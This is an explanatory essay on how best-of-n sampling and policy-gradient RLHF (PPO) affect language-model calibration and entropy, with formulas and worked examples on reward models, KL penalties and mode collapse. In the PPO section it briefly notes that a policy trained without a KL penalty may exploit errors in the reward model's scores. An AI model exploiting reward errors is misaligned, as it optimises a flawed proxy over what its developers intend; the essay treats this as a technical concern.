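# Calibration and entropy under best-of-n sampling and policy-gradient RLHF

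## The reported loss of calibration and the two ways of using a reward model

A language model is well calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to answers match how often those answers are right. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of getting a language model to give responses people prefer. People compare responses, a second model learns from those comparisons to score responses, and developers use the scores to improve the first model's responses. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the pre-trained model was highly calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that the finished model, which had gone through RLHF, was much less so.

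OpenAI named RLHF as the method of fine-tuning but withheld the details of training, so its comparison does not show what caused the loss of calibration. The loss may result from reinforcement learning, the obvious explanation, or from preferring high-scoring responses by any means. RLHF steers a model towards such responses, but developers can also get them without reinforcement learning, by drawing several responses from the unchanged model and keeping the one that scores highest.

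A usable distribution over answers lets people measure a model's uncertainty. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out that these estimates are well calibrated for larger models, which makes the models safer to use where mistakes have serious consequences. If the training algorithm alone spoils the estimates, a developer could keep them by selecting among the model's outputs instead of retraining it.

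### From text prediction to a reward model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. To generate text, the software randomly draws a token according to the model's probabilities for the next token, appends it to the sequence and repeats, so the same prompt can lead to different responses.

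In pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to minimise the average of −log p over a large body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss favours calibration. Suppose that in a certain context the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" the rest. A model that puts probability p on "yes" has an expected loss of −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which reaches its minimum of 0.61 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) at p = 0.7. An overconfident model with p = 0.9 has a higher loss of 0.76. So it isn't very surprising when a model that fits its training data well gives sensible probabilities, at least on text that resembles that data.

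The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, applies the same loss to a much smaller collection of prompts paired with good responses, usually written by people. It turns a model that continues documents into one that follows instructions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, why developers rarely stop there. Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct response to imitate. People also find it much easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one. The supervised fine-tuned model is usually the starting point for what follows, and in that role it is called the reference model, written π_ref.

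The comparisons go into a reward model. One pair in the survey by Liu and colleagues begins with the question whether the model knows who the South African president is. One language model replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised the user to check because political positions change. The human judge preferred the second. A reward model turns a large number of such verdicts into a score r(x, y) for any prompt and response, usually on the assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

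P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Developers build the reward model by taking a pre-trained language model, replacing its output layer with one that produces a single score, and adjusting the weights to maximize the probability of the recorded preferences.

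Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt would not change the result, and a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% probability. The reward model also scores each response on its own, without accounting for how often the language model gives it, so a wrong answer gets the same score whether it appears in 5% or 95% of samples. Any connection between a reward model and calibration therefore comes through the content and wording of individual responses.

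### Best-of-n and PPO

Best-of-n is the simpler way to use the scores. The software samples n responses to a prompt from the reference model, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a textbook with the same title as the survey) gives an example in which the four responses to the first prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so best-of-4 returns the first response. The procedure doesn't change the model's weights, so the next prompt goes to the same model. At n = 1, the user gets a single sample from the reference model. As n grows, the returned responses move further from what the reference model typically produces.

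Best-of-n sampling selects among a model's responses without training the model. Many people call it rejection sampling, but the term has other meanings. Lambert reserves it for a longer procedure, in which developers select the top responses and then fine-tune the model on them. Korbak and colleagues use it for filtering, in which the software discards an unacceptable sample and draws again. In statistics, where the term comes from, it means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and accepting or rejecting each draw to obtain samples from a harder one. These procedures can affect probabilities differently.

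Policy-gradient RLHF does change the weights. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model under training, and the best-known algorithm is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) places it beside several newer algorithms, among them GRPO and RLOO, and treats best-of-n as a popular alternative to the whole group. A round of PPO goes roughly like this:

1. The software samples responses to a batch of prompts from the current version of the model.
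2. The reward model scores each response, and the software subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model.
3. A further network, the critic, supplies an estimate of the score to expect, and the software compares the actual score with it.
4. The algorithm shifts the weights so that responses with better scores than expected become more probable and the rest less probable. It limits how much any response can gain or lose in one update by clipping the ratio between its new and old probability, which removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1.
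5. The next round draws fresh samples from the altered model.

Suppose the critic predicts 0.425, the average of the same four scores. Ignoring the penalty, the first response exceeds the prediction by 0.275 and the third by 0.075, so PPO raises the probability of both and lowers the probability of the two that fall short. Best-of-4 would have used only the fact that 0.7 is the largest score. The PPO update also changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, whereas best-of-n affects only one reply to one user. The update can therefore shift probabilities on questions that nobody scored, including exam questions.

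The penalty in step 2 rests on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over responses drawn from the trained model π, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). If training removed half of the reference model's responses, counted by probability, and doubled the probability of everything left, the divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. With the penalty included, PPO tries to maximise

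average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β is a number that the developers choose. In the example above, with β = 0.1, a response that the trained model gives twice as often as the reference model loses 0.1 × 0.69, so a score of 0.7 drops to about 0.63.

Liu and colleagues justify the penalty by noting that, without it, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit errors in the reward model's scores. Korbak and colleagues point out that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, a model that maximises average reward alone would, at the optimum, put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. The penalty changes the optimum so that the model keeps a spread of responses.

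Both methods depart from the reference model. In best-of-n sampling, n controls how far; in policy-gradient RLHF, β and the length of training do. Lambert notes that one can measure the KL divergence for best-of-n too, even though no weights change, because the selected responses have their own distribution. This makes it possible to compare the two methods.

### How to measure calibration and entropy

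To measure calibration, researchers collect many answers, record the model's confidence in each, and check which are right. Confidence can be, for instance, the probability the model assigns to the letter A, B, C or D. They group the answers into bins of similar confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its confidence in a reliability diagram, or calibration plot. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. For example, if 70 of the 100 answers in a bin are right and all were given at 90% confidence, the bin appears at 0.9 on the horizontal axis and 0.7 on the vertical, which is 0.2 below the diagonal.

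Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. If the data consist of the 100 overconfident answers and 300 answers given at 60% confidence, of which 180 are right, the second bin has no gap and the ECE is 100/400 × 0.2 = 0.05. Because the ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The first bin would have contributed just as much if 90 of its 100 answers had been right at a confidence of 70%.

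Calibration and accuracy are different properties. A model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every question has an ECE of zero when it is scored over all the options, even though its probabilities give no information about which option is correct. Training can therefore improve a model's answers while harming its calibration.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, whether or not anything in it is correct:

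H = −Σ p · log p

Four equally likely options have an entropy of ln 4, about 1.39 nats. If one option has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.17 nats. One can compute entropy over the next token, over whole responses, or over the final answers in those responses, and the results can differ. If a hundred responses are all worded differently but give the same answer, the entropy over responses is high while the entropy over answers is zero.

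A model can have low entropy and still be well calibrated, though informal discussion often conflates low entropy with bad calibration. A model that puts 97% on one option has low entropy, but it is well calibrated if that option is right 97% of the time. A drop in entropy causes miscalibration only when confidence rises by more than accuracy does.

### Two expectations

In January 2023 Charbel-Raphaël published *Compendium of problems with RLHF* on the forum LessWrong. One worry he listed was that reinforcement learning makes a model more goal-directed, meaning that it steers any text towards a rewarded subject, though he thought the resulting models "shouldn't be more directed than rejection sampling". He was not writing about calibration, but the same idea applies to it. If reinforcement learning concentrates a model's outputs only as much as selection by the same reward would, best-of-n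 should cause a comparable loss of calibration.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture about models drastically biased towards particular completions, suggests the opposite. It contrasts pre-training, whose objective favours calibration and as much entropy as the data allow, with reinforcement learning, and agrees with commenters that "it makes sense that RL kills entropy". On this view, the training algorithm causes some of the narrowing, and a method that leaves the weights unchanged should avoid that part. However, the OpenAI model that prompted the post turned out not to be an RLHF model.

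The two camps are less clearly divided than this suggests. Charbel-Raphaël also wrote, in the same list, that mode collapse is expected from reinforcement learning and that it follows when developers leave out the KL penalty. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a March 2023 reply to the Conjecture post, raised ordinary fine-tuning as another possible cause, since it usually has no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. Its authors knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than fine-tuning does.

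## What calibration means when outputs are chosen by best-of-n

The hope that best-of-n spares calibration rests on a short argument:

1. Calibration is a property of the probabilities that a model assigns.
2. For any given text, the weights fix those probabilities, and best-of-n leaves the weights alone.
3. So best-of-n leaves calibration unchanged.

The second premise is right. Lambert and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) both treat best-of-n as a way of choosing among finished outputs. But it matters which model supplies the samples. Best-of-n can also be used with a PPO-trained model, as Liu and colleagues note, and *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a language model to answer questions with a web browser, tried that combination. Selection then leaves the PPO-trained model's probabilities unchanged, whether or not they are well calibrated.

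The first premise is the weak point, because the argument covers only the reference model's token probabilities, such as the 70% it puts on the letter B. Someone who puts a question to a best-of-n system might rely on those probabilities, but they might instead rely on the best-of-n distribution, meaning how often the system would give the same answer if they asked again, or on the 90% confidence stated in the reply. One can compare any of these with how often the answers are right.

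The best-of-n distribution can be miscalibrated even when the reference model is calibrated. Suppose that on each of a large set of yes/no questions, the reference model gives one answer in 60% of its samples, and that this more common answer is right on 60% of the questions. The model is calibrated on these questions. Now suppose a reward model always scores the more common answer higher, whether or not it is right. Best-of-4 returns the less common answer only when all four samples give it, which happens 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6% of the time. The system now gives the more common answer about 97% of the time, but that answer is still right only 60% of the time. Selection changes the output distribution without changing the model's weights. The weights were also unchanged in *WebGPT*, where people preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its unselected ones 68% of the time.

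Best-of-n can also make stated confidence miscalibrated if the reward model scores confident wording higher. Suppose a reference model faces 200 easy questions and 200 hard ones. On the easy ones it is always right and always claims to be 90% sure. On the hard ones it is right half the time, and a quarter of its responses claim 90% while the rest claim 50%, regardless of whether they are right. With one sample per question, the model is perfectly calibrated: 250 responses claim 90% and 225 of them are right, while 150 claim 50% and 75 of them are right. With best-of-4 and a reward model that favors confidence, the reply to a hard question claims 90% whenever at least one of the four samples does, which happens 68% of the time. About 337 replies now claim 90%, but only 80% of them are right. Whether actual reward models favor confident wording has to be measured, but the fact that best-of-n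 leaves the weights unchanged doesn't rule it out.

### Unchanged probabilities on selected text

Even the reference model's own probabilities can be miscalibrated on answers chosen by best-of-n. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and took the probability of (A), which they call P(True). Best-of-n cannot change P(True) for a fixed question and proposed answer, but it does change which answers the model judges. Suppose that, before selection, 80% of the answers with a P(True) of 0.8 are right, but the reward model tends to score plausible-sounding wrong answers above right ones. Among the selected answers with a P(True) of 0.8, fewer than 80% will be right.

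A confidence estimate that is accurate for single samples can also be too low for a best-of-n system. The same researchers trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. They drew 30 samples per question and used the share of right answers as the target, so a question with 20 right answers has a target of 0.67. Suppose a model that predicts this target correctly is used with best-of-4 and a reward model that always scores right answers above wrong ones. The system fails only if all four samples are wrong, so it is right 80 times in 81, well above the P(IK) of 0.67.

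Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define calibration for a joint distribution of predictions and outcomes, which explains why both errors are possible. A change in the mix of cases can spoil calibration even if every individual prediction stays the same. The argument that unchanged weights preserve calibration therefore holds only for token probabilities measured on a fixed set of texts.

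A reward model is calibrated, in a different sense of the word, if the difference between two responses' scores correctly predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) plotted this frequency against the score difference. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the expected frequency at each difference, and the fit was slightly worse for a reward model trained on comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness than for one trained on helpfulness alone. Even a perfect fit wouldn't show how often the preferred answers are true. Best-of-n doesn't need this kind of calibration, since doubling every score would ruin it without changing which response wins. In PPO, doubling every score would have the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

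### Defining confidence in an answer

The yes/no example took for granted that one can tell when two responses give the same answer. With open questions this takes some work, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with different probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues handle it with a function B that maps each response to an answer class. The probability of a class k is the total probability of the responses in it:

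p(k | x) = Σ π(y | x), summed over all responses y with B(x, y) = k

The model's confidence on a question is the probability of its largest class. Its accuracy on that question is 1 if the largest class contains the true answer and 0 otherwise. The model is calibrated if, for every value c,

P(largest class is right | confidence = c) = c

Among the questions where the model has 70% confidence in its top answer, that answer should be right 70% of the time. This definition puts no condition on the probabilities of the other answers. A stricter version would, but it becomes intractable even to estimate when there are many possible answers.

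The researchers put five worked examples in the prompt and drew 50 responses per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset. For maths problems, with either short or step-by-step answers, they extracted the final answer with a text-matching rule. For trivia, they used a second language model to group equivalent answers, such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle". Confidence is the share of responses that give the most common answer, so if 35 of the 50 give Paris, 10 give Lyon and 5 give Marseille, the confidence is 70%. The researchers then computed a smoothed version of ECE that replaces the hard edges between bins with a kernel of width 0.05.

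If an answer's true share is 70%, the estimate from 50 samples has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The largest observed share also tends to be higher than the largest true share. For example, if four answers are equally likely, the most frequent one in a batch of 50 will have a share of about 32% on average, although its true share is 25%.

Replacing π with π^(n) extends the definition to best-of-n. Each of the 50 responses must then be the best of n separate draws, so best-of-16 would take 800 reference samples per question unless one estimates the distribution more efficiently. Nakkiran and colleagues list best-of-n selection among the factors that may affect calibration, but their experiments vary the model, the dataset and the response style.

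Best-of-n selection can change which class is largest, because the reward model may give higher scores to an answer that the reference model produces less often. Confidence and accuracy then both change. The definition also measures accuracy on the most common answer, whereas a user receives a single response. If the right answer has a share of 40% and three wrong answers have 20% each, the accuracy on that question is 1, but a single response is right only 40% of the time.

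In a best-of-n system, the fraction of samples that agree with the selected answer estimates how often the reference model gives that answer. The system could report this fraction as its confidence, showing 50% if two of four samples agree. But the fraction doesn't account for the reward model's choice, which may be good evidence that the answer is right or no evidence at all. Calibration of either the reference model or the best-of-n distribution wouldn't guarantee that the reported confidence is calibrated.

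### Why next-token probabilities are hard to get

PPO produces a network that outputs a probability for every possible next token, whereas best-of-n produces only text. Best-of-n still has next-token probabilities in principle, since one could run the system a million times on the same prompt and measure the share of replies that begin with "Yes". Computing that share directly requires the probability that the system returns each whole response.

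Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive it for the case where no two responses have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that one sample from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner of n draws scores no higher than y exactly when all n draws do, which has probability F(y)^n. Subtracting the cases in which all n draws score strictly lower gives

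π^(n)(y | x) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Now let u be the text of the response so far and a a candidate for the next token. The probability of a is the share of the replies beginning with u that continue with a:

π^(n)(a | x, u) = Σ π^(n)(y | x) over all y that begin with ua / Σ π^(n)(y | x) over all y that begin with u

To see what goes into the ratio, suppose the prompt is "Is a tomato a fruit?" and the reference model has only four possible responses. The model starts its response with "Yes" 60% of the time.

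| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best-of-4 probability | Best-of-4 if "No, not in cooking." scores 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No." | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.0081 |
| "Yes." | 0.30 | 1 | 0.1215 | 0.1215 |
| "No, not in cooking." | 0.10 | 2 | 0.1105 | 0.3439 |
| "Yes, botanically." | 0.30 | 3 | 0.7599 | 0.5265 |

For "Yes.", F is 0.6 and F⁻ is 0.3, so its best-of-4 probability is 0.6⁴ − 0.3⁴ = 0.1215. Adding the best-of-4 probabilities of the two responses that begin with "Yes" gives that first token a probability of 0.88, up from 0.60. After "No", the probability of a comma is 0.1105 / (0.0081 + 0.1105) = 0.93, up from 0.25.

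In the last column, only the score of "No, not in cooking." changes, from 2 to 4, and the probability of starting with "Yes" falls from 0.88 to 0.65. The reference model and the scores of all responses that begin with "Yes" stay the same. So the probability of the first token depends on the rewards of all the responses, including those that begin with the other token.

The sums are easy with four responses, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ responses of 20 tokens, which is too many to sum over. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) encounters the same obstacle with models tuned on preference data, where it is easy to compute a score for any complete response but hard to compute the next-token distribution.

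Scoring each token by the average reward of the responses that begin with it can give the wrong probability. In the example, the average is 2 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No". Treating the two tokens as two responses with those scores gives "Yes" a probability of 1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.97, but the correct figure is 0.88. The change in reward raises the average for "No" to 1, which is still below 2, so this method still gives 0.97, while the correct figure falls to 0.65.

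More careful shortcuts have similar problems. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* shows that combining models' probabilities one token at a time is correct only in special cases, such as when the total weight of the possible continuations is the same whichever token comes next. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) examines methods that steer each token with a reward model trained on partial responses. The resulting distribution is a ratio of two different RLHF policies, one for each prefix length, and does not in general match a single RLHF policy over whole responses.

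One can also write the probability as a correction to the reference model. Give each response the weight w(y) = π^(n)(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), and let W(u) be the average weight of the responses that the reference model would produce after u. Then

π^(n)(a | x, u) = π_ref(a | x, u) · W(ua) / W(u)

In the original example, the two "Yes" responses have weights of 0.405 and 2.533, which average 1.469, and 0.6 × 1.469 = 0.88 as before. Before the first token, W(u) is 1. When every response is very improbable, *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the weight as n · Q^(n−1), where Q is the share of reference samples that score no higher. In best-of-4, a response near the very top has a weight close to 4, and a median response has a weight of 0.5.

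PPO's target distribution has the same form, with weights proportional to exp(r/β), so its next-token probabilities also depend on averages over completions. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the sum over future tokens is generally intractable, so a language model learns to output the resulting conditional probabilities directly. PPO training adjusts that model, but best-of-n has no model trained to output its conditional probabilities. The averages must instead be estimated, for instance by sampling completions from each candidate prefix, a method that *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes for judging unfinished solutions.

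So an interface that prints token probabilities beside a best-of-n reply will normally print the reference model's probabilities. In the tomato example, it would show 60% for "Yes", although the best-of-n system begins with "Yes" 88% of the time.

### An exam scored by letter probabilities

A multiple-choice exam illustrates these distinctions because one can score it without generating a response. Kadavath and colleagues gave the model a question with lettered options and read the probabilities it assigned to the letters. Suppose a developer uses the same reference model and reward model to build two products. One uses best-of-n to select replies to chat prompts, and the other uses a model trained with PPO on the same prompts. The developer then gives both models the exam, which contains no questions that the reward model scored.

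The best-of-n product has exactly the letter probabilities of the reference model, so its calibration plot is the same too. PPO gives no such guarantee. Suppose it raises the probability of a chat reply y to a prompt x. Leaving aside clipping and the penalty, one step moves the weights by about η · A · ∇log π(y | x), where η is the step size and A is the amount by which the score beat the critic's prediction. To a first approximation, the log-probability of the letter B on an exam question q then changes by

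Δ log π(B | q) ≈ η · A · ∇log π(B | q) · ∇log π(y | x)

The last two factors are vectors with one entry per weight, and their dot product is zero only if they are perpendicular. There is no general reason to expect them to be, since the same weights produce the chat reply and the letter. The KL penalty doesn't prevent the change either, because PPO computes it on responses to the training prompts, which don't include exam questions.

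Training on chat prompts can affect the exam result because the model uses the same weights for both. If it stored a separate table of probabilities for every prompt, PPO on chat prompts would not affect the exam result, whatever the reward. Any training that updates the weights can have this effect, including supervised fine-tuning on chat transcripts. A worse exam result after RLHF therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the decline, unless the model was also tested just before reinforcement learning.

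Kadavath and colleagues ran a version of this test. They took a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless in conversation and checked it on three separate evaluations. Its calibration looked very poor until they rescaled its probabilities. They found this unsurprising because reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards the behaviour that earns the most reward. That directly explains narrower replies in chat, but it explains the evaluation results only if the narrowing also spread to other kinds of prompts. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The recipe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts RLHF from a context-distilled model, one already fine-tuned to behave as if a fixed prompt preceded every conversation, whereas the calibration paper otherwise studied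 pure language models.

Best-of-n on chat prompts can't cause this kind of loss. Best-of-n can affect an exam, though, if the developer applies it to the exam questions. With n = 4, the software would sample four answer letters, score them and return the highest-scoring one. Each response is a single token, so the sum over completions has only one term and the best-of-n probability is easy to compute. If the reference model puts 40% on B and the reward model ranks B highest, best-of-4 returns B with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%. Reading the letter probabilities directly from the network would give 40% for B.

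## How each method changes the probabilities of answers

When every answer is a single letter, the best-of-n probability is simple to calculate. PPO has no equally simple formula, because the result depends on how training goes. But the objective that PPO maximises has a known optimum, which one can compare with the best-of-n distribution. This comparison applies only to prompts on which the reward model scores the responses, not to side effects on other prompts, such as unscored exam questions.

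### The optimum of the KL-penalised objective

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

To find the maximum, multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescale so that the results sum to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

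J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π*, called the reward-tilted optimum, is the unique maximum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which uses this formula to train on preferences without a reinforcement-learning loop, notes that Z is expensive to estimate because it sums over every possible response. It also proves that adding a term to the reward that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimum unchanged.

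Z disappears when we compare two responses:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) · exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

The tilt multiplies the odds between two responses by a factor that depends on their rewards and β but not on their initial probabilities. With β = 0.5 and a reward difference of 1, the factor is e² ≈ 7.4. If the higher-reward response started at 50%, it rises to 88%, and if it started at 10%, it rises to 45%.

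The reference odds remain in the formula, so any imbalance in the reference model also carries over to the optimum. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse. Suppose the reference model gives A 99% of the time and B 1%, but 60% of people prefer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r_A − r_B) is then 40/60. With β = 1, the odds of A fall from 99 to 66, and the optimum still gives A 98.5% of the time. The reference model causes this problem, so replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove it.

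### Reaching the same optimum without training

One can draw samples from π* while leaving the reference model's weights alone. In exact rejection sampling, the software draws a response y, accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise draws again. The probability of drawing and accepting a particular response is

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−r_max/β)

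The last factor is the same for every response, so it cancels when we divide by the total probability of acceptance, leaving π*. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) states this as a folklore result and notes that β is often small, which makes acceptances rare. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 point below the maximum has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being accepted. Best-of-n avoids a long wait by always returning a response after n draws.

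Soft best-of-n, a compromise between the two methods, also draws a fixed number of responses, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). In a large enough batch, each response appears roughly in proportion to its probability under π_ref, so the random pick weights π_ref by exp(r/β), as the tilt does. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) proves that for bounded rewards the output distribution approaches the RLHF optimum as the batch grows. As β goes to zero with the batch size fixed, soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n.

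A policy-gradient run that fully converged to π* would therefore give exactly the same answer probabilities as rejection sampling from the unmodified reference model. It would lose the same amount of calibration on these prompts, and the loss would come from the reward and the choice of β. Reinforcement learning itself can affect these probabilities only where training departs from the optimum.

There are reasons to expect such departures. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses gradient ascent on average reward, without a KL penalty. For two outcomes with probabilities p_i and p_j, the logarithm of their ratio changes at the rate

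p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where a is the advantage, the amount by which an outcome's reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model gives one right answer 50% of the time, another right answer 30% and a wrong answer 20%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both right answers have an advantage of 0.2. The two terms are 0.10 and 0.06, and the more common right answer gains on the other even though the reward treats them alike. As its lead grows, so does the difference between the terms. The reward-tilted optimum would keep the two right answers at 5 to 3, and so would best-of-n with ties broken at random. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards 5 to 3, but when β is small the pull is weak, and training may stop before it has had much effect.

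A network may also be unable to represent π*. By the identity for J(π), training then favours the available policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). This divergence is large if the policy often gives responses that π* makes very rare, but small if the policy only leaves out many of the responses that π* allows, so a narrow policy can score better than a broad one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with bigram policies, which choose each token by looking only at the previous one. Across eight random base models, between 25% and 42% of sequences were valid before training. Under a weak KL penalty, validity approached 100% while entropy collapsed. Other bigram policies were closer to the target distribution than the trained ones, including one that was much closer even though only 43% of its sequences were valid. Real language models are far less restricted than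 bigram models, so the experiment establishes the mechanism but not how large the effect is in practice.

The KL penalty keeps the optimum from putting all the probability on the single best response, but *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that the optimum still tends to be concentrated when regularisation is weak and all correct answers get equal rewards, both of which are common in practice. The formula for the odds explains part of this, since equal rewards leave the odds between two correct answers the same as in the reference model. If the reference model gives one correct answer a thousand times less often than another, a perfectly trained model will too.

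### How far best-of-n can move a probability

The best-of-n probability of a response is F^n − (F⁻)^n, where F is the chance that a reference sample scores no higher than the response and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If different responses never share a score, F − F⁻ is the response's own reference probability, and the expression factorises:

π^(n)(y) = π_ref(y) · [F^(n−1) + F^(n−2) · F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(n−1)]

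The bracket has n terms, each at most 1, so best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by at most n. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) writes the bracket as F^(n−1) times a correction between 1 and n that accounts for drawing the same response more than once. F^(n−1) shrinks exponentially with n for low-ranked responses. The correction is smallest for the worst response, because best-of-n selects it only if all n draws produce it.

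The best-of-n limit also applies to answers, because an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the responses that give it. An answer that appears in 2% of reference samples can't appear in more than 8% of best-of-4 replies, however high its reward. The reward-tilted optimum has no such limit, and can raise an answer from 2% to nearly 100% if the reward difference is large enough relative to β.

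The size of the overall shift has a well-known formula. Suppose no two of the n draws ever tie, whether because two responses share a score or because the same response comes up twice. Then the bracket is n · Q^(n−1), where Q is the response's rank among reference samples on a scale from 0 to 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this weight over the selected responses:

KL(π^(n) ‖ π_ref) = log n + (n − 1) · E[log Q] = log n − (n − 1)/n

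The last step holds because Q for the winner is the largest of n uniform random numbers, so its logarithm averages −1/n. The formula gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4 and 3.17 nats for best-of-64.

Beirami and colleagues show that this value is only an upper bound, although many papers have treated it as exact. This is true even when different responses always have different scores, because a model with finitely many responses can still draw the same one twice. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* that the value is exact if there are infinitely many responses, each has its own reward, and the rewards have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

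The bound can be far off when there are few possible responses. In an example by Beirami and colleagues, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward model prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 1/2^n. The true divergence is

log 2 − h(1/2^n)

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For n = 4 this comes to 0.46 nats, compared with 0.64 from the formula. For n = 64 the true value is still only 0.69 nats, or log 2, while the formula gives 3.17. The true value can never exceed log 2, but the formula grows without limit.

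The researchers also propose an estimate based on the reference probability of the selected response. For the coin with n = 4, it gives 0.50 nats, which is much closer to the true value. They prove that the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference model's most likely response. If no response has a probability above 0.001, the error for best-of-4 is at most 0.024 nats. The formula therefore works well for long responses, since each one is improbable, but badly for multiple-choice letters.

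Calibration depends on the probabilities of answers, though, and many responses can share one answer. Grouping responses by answer never increases the KL divergence. Suppose a model writes hundreds of differently worded explanations, half ending in "yes" and half in "no". Best-of-64 changes the distribution over explanations by a KL divergence of about 3.17 nats, but the distribution over the two answers can change by at most 0.69 nats, and it won't change if the reward model scores only prose style. The KL divergence over whole responses therefore doesn't measure how much confidence in the answer has changed.

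### Best-of-n as the optimum for another reward

In the no-ties case, the weight Q^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) · log Q). This has the form exp(r/β), with log Q as the reward r and 1/(n − 1) as β. Best-of-n therefore samples from the RLHF optimum for a transformed reward. Sessa and colleagues prove an exact version that adds the correction for repeated draws. For best-of-4, β is 1/3, and a larger n means a weaker penalty.

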